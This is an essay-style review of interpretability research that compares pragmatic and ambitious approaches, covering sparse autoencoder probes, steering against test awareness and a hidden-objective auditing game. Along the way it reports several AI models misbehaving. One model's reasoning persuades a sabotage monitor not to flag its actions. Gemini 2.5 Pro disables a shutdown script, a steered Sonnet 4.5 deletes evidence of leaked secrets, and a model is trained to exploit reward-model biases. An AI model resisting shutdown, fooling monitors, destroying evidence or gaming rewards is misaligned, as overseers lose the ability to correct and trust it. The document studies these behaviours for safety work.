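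These figures are suggestive, but a description that calls a payment page real may reflect only how realistic the page looks, as with the descriptions that suggested test awareness. It would help to compare the 19% with the rate in a test where the internet really was simulated. The labels offered as evidence of rationalisation are uncertain in the same way. After the incident, researchers asked the model whether its actions could do harm. In 103 of 2,430 answers that described them as harmless (4%), the autoencoder repeatedly produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the phrase may describe only the text.

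Anthropic calls the internal evidence inconclusive on its own, and says it only weakly suggests that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It trusts the tools behind this evidence less than written reasoning and answers to questions, mainly because researchers have less experience with the tools. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and they couldn't find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. Anthropic still withdrew its July interpretation, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

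The assessment led Anthropic to change its testing and monitoring. Its tests before release had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was real, so it added one. It also found that a monitor designed to catch sabotage and reckless behaviour would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor too. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic is now trying to make the monitor harder to persuade.

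Anthropic also concluded that it had been wrong to train Mythos 5 without some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It compared the finished model with a version that had received a wider set of them from the middle of training onwards. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the finished model averaged about 4.1 and the other version about 2.8. The evidence for each of these changes came from what the models did and wrote, and did not depend on examining their activations.

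## Usefulness as the standard for an explanation

Some researchers would judge every explanation by its usefulness. They consider it good enough if it helps with a task that matters, and unnecessary if a simpler method helps just as much. Anthropic, for example, could decide what to change after the cybersecurity incidents without first explaining what had happened in the models' activations. Because the standard is usefulness rather than completeness, a rough account of one mechanism can meet it even if a complete account of a network does not.

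Judging an explanation by its usefulness is the main idea behind *pragmatic interpretability*, which tries to solve particular safety problems with whatever methods work. *Ambitious interpretability* aims to understand networks fully, usually by breaking them into parts people can understand. Many researchers do some of each, so they mostly disagree about what to prioritize over the next few years.

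### The argument in 2023

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research debated the question with Neel Nanda and Oliver Habryka in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023). One position was that the field's results weren't yet useful outside interpretability, and that nobody had a plausible account of how they would solve hard problems such as checking a model for deception. Funders could still support the field while it is young, as governments sometimes subsidise an industry before it can compete. But a project should have either a task on which people can measure its progress or a clear argument that it will be useful one day, and eventually somebody has to compare it with other methods.

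The other position was that networks contain much more understandable structure than they might have, and that an explanation could be useful without covering everything. The participants discussed an attention head in GPT-2 Small that mostly discourages the model from repeating earlier words. An account in which the head does only this preserved 77% of its effect on the model's loss, but a more specific account preserved only 30–40%. The sceptical side thought this was far too little, because safety might require "many nines of reliability". The reply was that what makes a newer model more dangerous than an older one may be a few crucial cases that only the newer model gets right.

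If that reply is correct, the percentages are weak evidence of whether the explanation is useful, and someone would have to try the explanation on a task that depends on those cases.

### How the pragmatic approach works

Two years later, Nanda's team adopted much of the sceptical position. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda and seven Google DeepMind colleagues published in December 2025, credits Greenblatt and Shlegeris, among others, with making these points earlier. The team had been disappointed by progress, including its own, towards reverse-engineering whole networks. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, backup components made ablations hard to interpret, and models increasingly relied on long written reasoning and tools. Models had also begun to behave in ways that safety researchers urgently wanted to explain, such as recognising when they were being tested.

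A project in this style starts from a goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. The team calls this goal a "North Star". It usually concerns future models, so researchers choose a proxy task they can attempt on current ones. They check this choice by asking whether success on the task would make them believe they were closer to the goal. For example, if the goal is to identify the hidden aims of future systems, the proxy task might be to find an aim that colleagues have planted in a current model.

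Researchers then try the easiest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering the model or training a probe. They develop something more complicated only if these fail. The team followed this rule when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been warned that it would be shut down before it finished them. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes it did, even when it was instructed to allow the shutdown.

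The model's written reasoning suggested it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When the researchers told it that the shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. They stopped there, without examining any activations. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain the same behaviour in other models.

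Google DeepMind also lets researchers explore a setting out of curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, after which they have to find a task on which their insight makes a difference. If they can't, they may extend the period once before moving on. In one such project, researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it came from. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. The base model could continue quite well from "Wait" but was bad at producing it at the right points. So the researchers generated the text with the base model and used the reasoning model only to determine when to go back, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

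The task in that project tested understanding and had no obvious safety use. In Google DeepMind's view, a proxy task can be as simple as a prediction that might turn out wrong, provided it tests something connected to a goal that matters. The prediction should also make sense to someone who doesn't believe in the researchers' concepts. For example, "Steering with this direction makes the model blackmail people more often" is better evidence than "this feature has an effect and its label mentions tests".

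So the pragmatic standard still allows explanations. It mainly excludes scores that researchers can improve for years without learning whether they have achieved anything. The team thinks it made the mistake of pursuing such scores with sparse autoencoders.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In 2024 the team worked on making its autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for the features to be useful. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the same team reported how the features performed on a practical problem.

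The researchers tested ways to detect from a model's activations whether a user wanted help with something harmful. They compared an ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in the activations, with probes that could use only one or a few autoencoder features. They expected the ordinary probe to do better on data like its training data, but thought the feature probes would do better on unfamiliar prompts because the ordinary probe might pick up accidental patterns.

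They trained the probes on 4,046 examples from Google's Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt meant to get round a model's refusals. Some of the harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. The final test had 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that hadn't appeared in training.

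The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar test. The best single feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe using around 20 features did fit them, but it transferred less well than the ordinary probe, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

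The autoencoder had also lost relevant information. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on its reconstructions instead of the real activations, the probe's AUROC fell by only about 0.001 on the training data, but by 0.04 to 0.05 on the unfamiliar test data. Someone who checked the reconstructions only on familiar prompts would hardly have noticed the loss.

The autoencoder did help in one way, by revealing an accidental difference between the datasets. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts was active on question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. Removing them presumably helped the ordinary probe too, so the comparison understates what the features contributed.

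Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same on a wide range of datasets. Feature probes outperformed simpler methods only rarely, for instance when many of the training labels were wrong. Simpler methods could also find the faults in datasets. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a commentary on the same research, describes a pattern in which the features looked promising, but their advantage disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative.

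These results are good evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect something for which researchers already have labelled examples, but weaker evidence about what went wrong. Smith and colleagues list several possible reasons, including that the autoencoder missed the relevant concepts and that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of concepts. In hindsight, they weren't sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have performed best. A proxy task can show that a method failed and still leave researchers unsure whether to repair the method, abandon it or choose a better task.

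The team decided to do less research on sparse autoencoders, mainly because other groups had found similar results for steering and for removing knowledge from models. It kept them as a tool for noticing things nobody had thought to look for. For example, researchers studying why models make up facts came across features that seemed to track whether the model had any information about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer instead of responding that it didn't know, or refuse a question it could easily have answered.

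### Steering a model away from noticing tests

Google DeepMind's main example of success is Anthropic's attempt to find out how much Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in tests depended on the model detecting that it was being tested. Anthropic describes this work in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report it published with the model in 2025.

One test put Sonnet 4.5 in 100 invented scenarios where it could do something unethical, often for its own benefit. It never did, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that the scenario looked like a test. The researchers collected 14 directions in its activations that might represent this suspicion. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following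 is a real scenario". The researchers then steered against each direction while the model worked through the scenarios.

Every direction made the model mention tests less often, and some also made it misbehave. Most directions caused misbehaviour in 1% to 5% of scenarios or in none, and the highest rate was 8–9%. In one scenario, a scheduled check was about to reveal that an AI assistant had been sharing its company's secrets. Sonnet 4.5 refused to destroy the evidence when it wasn't steered, but under steering it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Steering against ten randomly chosen features never caused misbehaviour, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the results.

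Google DeepMind concludes that the tests had stopped measuring alignment and that interpretability researchers fixed them, using a direction from a single pair of prompts and a very incomplete understanding of the model. Anthropic's own results support a more modest conclusion:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 with steering | The earlier Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | 0% | at most 8–9% | about 11% |
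| 50 chances to sabotage research | 0% | at most a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the first test, the difference between the steered model and Sonnet 4 could easily be due to chance. On the second, the steered Sonnet 4.5 still behaved far better than Sonnet 4. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model had really improved, and that only part of its good behaviour came from noticing tests. The simple method's advantage is also less clear than it seems, because in a separate set of longer conversations, a direction from a pair of prompts and a sparse autoencoder feature each increased several kinds of worrying behaviour.

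A more basic difficulty is that the 8–9% is evidence about behaviour outside tests only if steering made the model take the scenarios as real and changed little else. A direction might also contain something about ethics, and subtracting it would then make the model behave worse for an unrelated reason. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, because neither the prompts nor the feature labels mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. Steering may also have made the model think less carefully. When the steered model deleted the files, it didn't reason about whether to do so, which was unusual for misbehaviour in these scenarios.

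The researchers also checked whether four of the features predicted misbehaviour when nobody was steering the model. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, the features predicted it only weakly, even among responses that didn't mention tests. They therefore explain only a small part of why the model behaved well in one response and badly in another.

I think this example supports the pragmatic approach more than it supports the broader version, which holds that usefulness can replace the other standards. The researchers got a useful warning from a partial explanation. But how much anyone should worry about the 8–9% depends on whether the steered direction represents what they think it does, which is a question about the model's mechanism.

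### Finding a hidden objective

The clearest test of whether interpretability helps people find a problem is a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic organised in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The model they built, which researchers later used to test natural language autoencoders, secretly exploited the biases of reward models. Four teams had up to three days to work out what was wrong with it, without knowing how it had been trained.

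Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, failed. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective, and searches of the training data.

Interpretability was therefore part of a successful investigation, but we can't tell from the game how much it contributed. Every team with the weights also had the data, so we don't know whether a team with only one of them would have won. Google DeepMind, which admires the study, points out that a small part of the data consisted of obviously suspicious documents. Some of the solutions were in effect elaborate searches for those documents by meaning, and Google DeepMind doubts that this would work on a real case.

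The later experiments with natural language autoencoders separate the two kinds of access better. The autoencoders helped only the AI auditors who couldn't search the documents. Developers normally have their own training data, but they may still need interpretability, because if a model acquires a bad objective by accident, the data may not contain any document describing it. A fairer version of the game would plant an objective through rewards alone and give some teams the weights without the data.

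### What success on a proxy rules out

The pragmatic approach depends on success carrying over from a current proxy task to a future goal. Joshi and colleagues object that success on the proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would also solve the proxy task but fail at the real goal. This requirement is a form of identifiability, so researchers who take the pragmatic approach still face the theoretical questions they hoped to avoid.

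Suppose a lie detector catches 95% of the lies in a test. It might respond to lying, or to sentences in the model's reasoning such as "I should lie now", and we initially consider these equally likely. If every lie in the test comes with such a sentence, both kinds of detector would do equally well, so we can't tell from the result which one we have. Now suppose the test also includes lies that the model doesn't mention, and that a detector that responds to lying has a 95% chance of passing, while one that responds to the sentences has only a 5% chance. If the detector passes, the probability that it responds to lying rises from 50% to 95%.

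Google DeepMind uses almost the same lie detector example to warn against trusting a proxy too much, and recommends testing on different kinds of data. Both sides therefore want harder tests. Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to state in advance which assumptions make a result carry over, so that people can check them before relying on it. They think sparse autoencoders failed on unfamiliar data because the training data didn't determine which features should carry over, and they recommend constraining and evaluating autoencoders better instead of discarding them.

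The ordinary probe is an awkward case for them because it carried over almost perfectly in one test, although nobody had shown that its direction was the only one consistent with the training data. They could correctly reply that this success doesn't tell us where the probe will fail, but a company that has to choose a detector this month would reasonably choose the probe.

### Whether measured tasks crowd out understanding

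*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (Yogesh, 2026) makes a different objection, about how rewarding results on tasks changes a field. Researchers who work with a model's internals face difficulties that other researchers don't, and the pragmatic standard requires them to beat methods without those difficulties. Yogesh argues that work that reveals something real about a model but loses to a simple probe will stop, while work that wins the comparison will continue even if it teaches nobody anything about the model. Yogesh would prefer researchers to commit either to understanding models or to improving the measured result, and thinks natural language autoencoders do badly at both, because their explanations can contain made-up claims and nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which claim.

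The example is weaker than the general argument, because those autoencoders did help auditors who had no other way to find the hidden objective. Under the pragmatic standard, as Google DeepMind states it, a successful prediction also counts as a result. But predictions about how a network works are harder to compare than scores on a safety test, and a team under pressure could easily start to consider only the scores.

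The history of the steering experiment supports Yogesh's worry to some extent. According to Google DeepMind, it began when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered a model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds measurable tasks valuable for checking an idea at the end of a project, but not much help during it. An early target might even have done harm here, because researchers who set out to increase the rate of misbehaviour could have found a direction that simply made the model worse. Google DeepMind accepts that Lindsey's team has been unusually successful at open-ended work, but says most people shouldn't copy the team, which sees new models before almost anyone else and has very good judgement about what to pursue.

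A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from many modest improvements, which could substantially reduce the risk from AI. Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research might produce the most important breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But its claim is about which project the next researcher should choose, and it thinks too many people already choose undirected research, because they enjoy it.

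### The case for understanding everything

Four days after the pragmatic manifesto, Leo Gao of OpenAI published a reply in a personal capacity, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment provides a little information, and the resulting picture can be confusing or wrong. A proper debugger shows the whole state of the program and often reveals several false assumptions at once.

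Gao also argues that future AI will probably be very different from current models, so a fix that works now may stop working. People who understand why it works are more likely to foresee that a new kind of model will break it.

Gao argues that ambitious work does have good ways to measure progress. Researchers can replace a network's activations with the ones their explanations predict and measure how much performance drops, or apply causal scrubbing to their circuits. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these measures. Gao takes this to mean that there is plenty of room to improve, and wants the field to give more credit to people who meet stricter tests, even when the behaviour they explain is no more impressive than before.

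The evidence for recent progress comes from a method of training networks with very few connections. The 2022 circuit for the Mary and John sentences involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao reports that the new networks perform tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons in total, and that people can often fully understand such a circuit in a day. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers built new networks that were easy to understand instead of explaining an existing one. Randomly chosen neurons from these networks are also much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

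One critic asked in the comments what full understanding could mean, given that a person can't hold in mind all the detail in a large model. It might mean being able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of an answer, a person would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. The critic saw little reason to call the project ambitious if good but uncertain answers are enough.

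A commenter on Gao's side gave what I think is the best reason to continue. Once developers use a signal from inside a model to decide how to train it, they reward the model for hiding whatever produces the signal. A probe for deception might then stop working just as deception became common. Someone who understood the mechanism could correct the cause of the deception, and might more easily notice that the model had begun to hide something. This argument is plausible, but it depends on understanding a large model better than anyone has so far.

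### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team was for years the best-known group working towards complete understanding. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. It now gives more weight to research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic science, including studies that describe a model's thinking at several levels of abstraction rather than always starting from its smallest parts.

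The main reason for using this standard is that safety researchers now need interpretability for their work. They want to catch misbehaviour while a model is training or in use, and incidents like the attacks on real computer systems have created demand for investigations into their causes. They also want to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour, because attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed it only in narrow contexts.

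Another reason is that reading a model's written reasoning, one of the simple methods that pragmatists recommend trying first, works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing that reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants to improve methods that examine activations directly, and to start using them.

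Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved towards usefulness, but for partly different reasons. In 2025, Google DeepMind was impressed by how much researchers could learn without looking inside a model. A year later, Anthropic was worried that researchers would soon learn less that way. Both teams were well informed, and they judged other work more urgent than full understanding at a time when they had models in use that sometimes misbehaved. Neither announcement is evidence that full understanding is impossible.

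### What would count against each side

Google DeepMind says it would welcome a complicated method from ambitious research if the method clearly worked on an important task. The most direct evidence against its position would therefore be a safety problem that prompts, probes and steering all failed to solve, but that researchers solved by reverse-engineering part of a modern model in detail. Tracking methods over time could also provide evidence, because the team argues that results on current models are one of the best ways to predict what will work on future ones. If the methods that best suppress test awareness in one generation of models were no better than average in the next, proxy tasks would have failed at their main purpose.

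Gao's own measures offer a way to test ambitious research. The case for full understanding would be much weaker if the strictest measures still gave every method a score of zero after several more years, or if simple circuits kept appearing only in networks that researchers had built to contain them. Gao accepts that full understanding may turn out to be impossible but sets no deadline. The commenter who worried about models hiding things would call a line of research promising if it could lead somewhere within ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, so very little that happens next year could count against it. Pragmatists can also explain away any failure by blaming the choice of proxy task.

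*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* proposes testing an explanation by using it to improve a small model. Researchers would choose a task that a large model does vastly better than a small one, work out how the large model does it, and build their explanation into the small model. The explanation would pass if it brought the small model 80% of the way to the large one's performance. I would also compare this with simply training the small model on the large model's answers. If the explanation did better, pragmatists would have a result on a measurable task that came from understanding a mechanism. Supporters of full understanding would have to say what their explanations had left out if explanations kept doing worse on one task after another.
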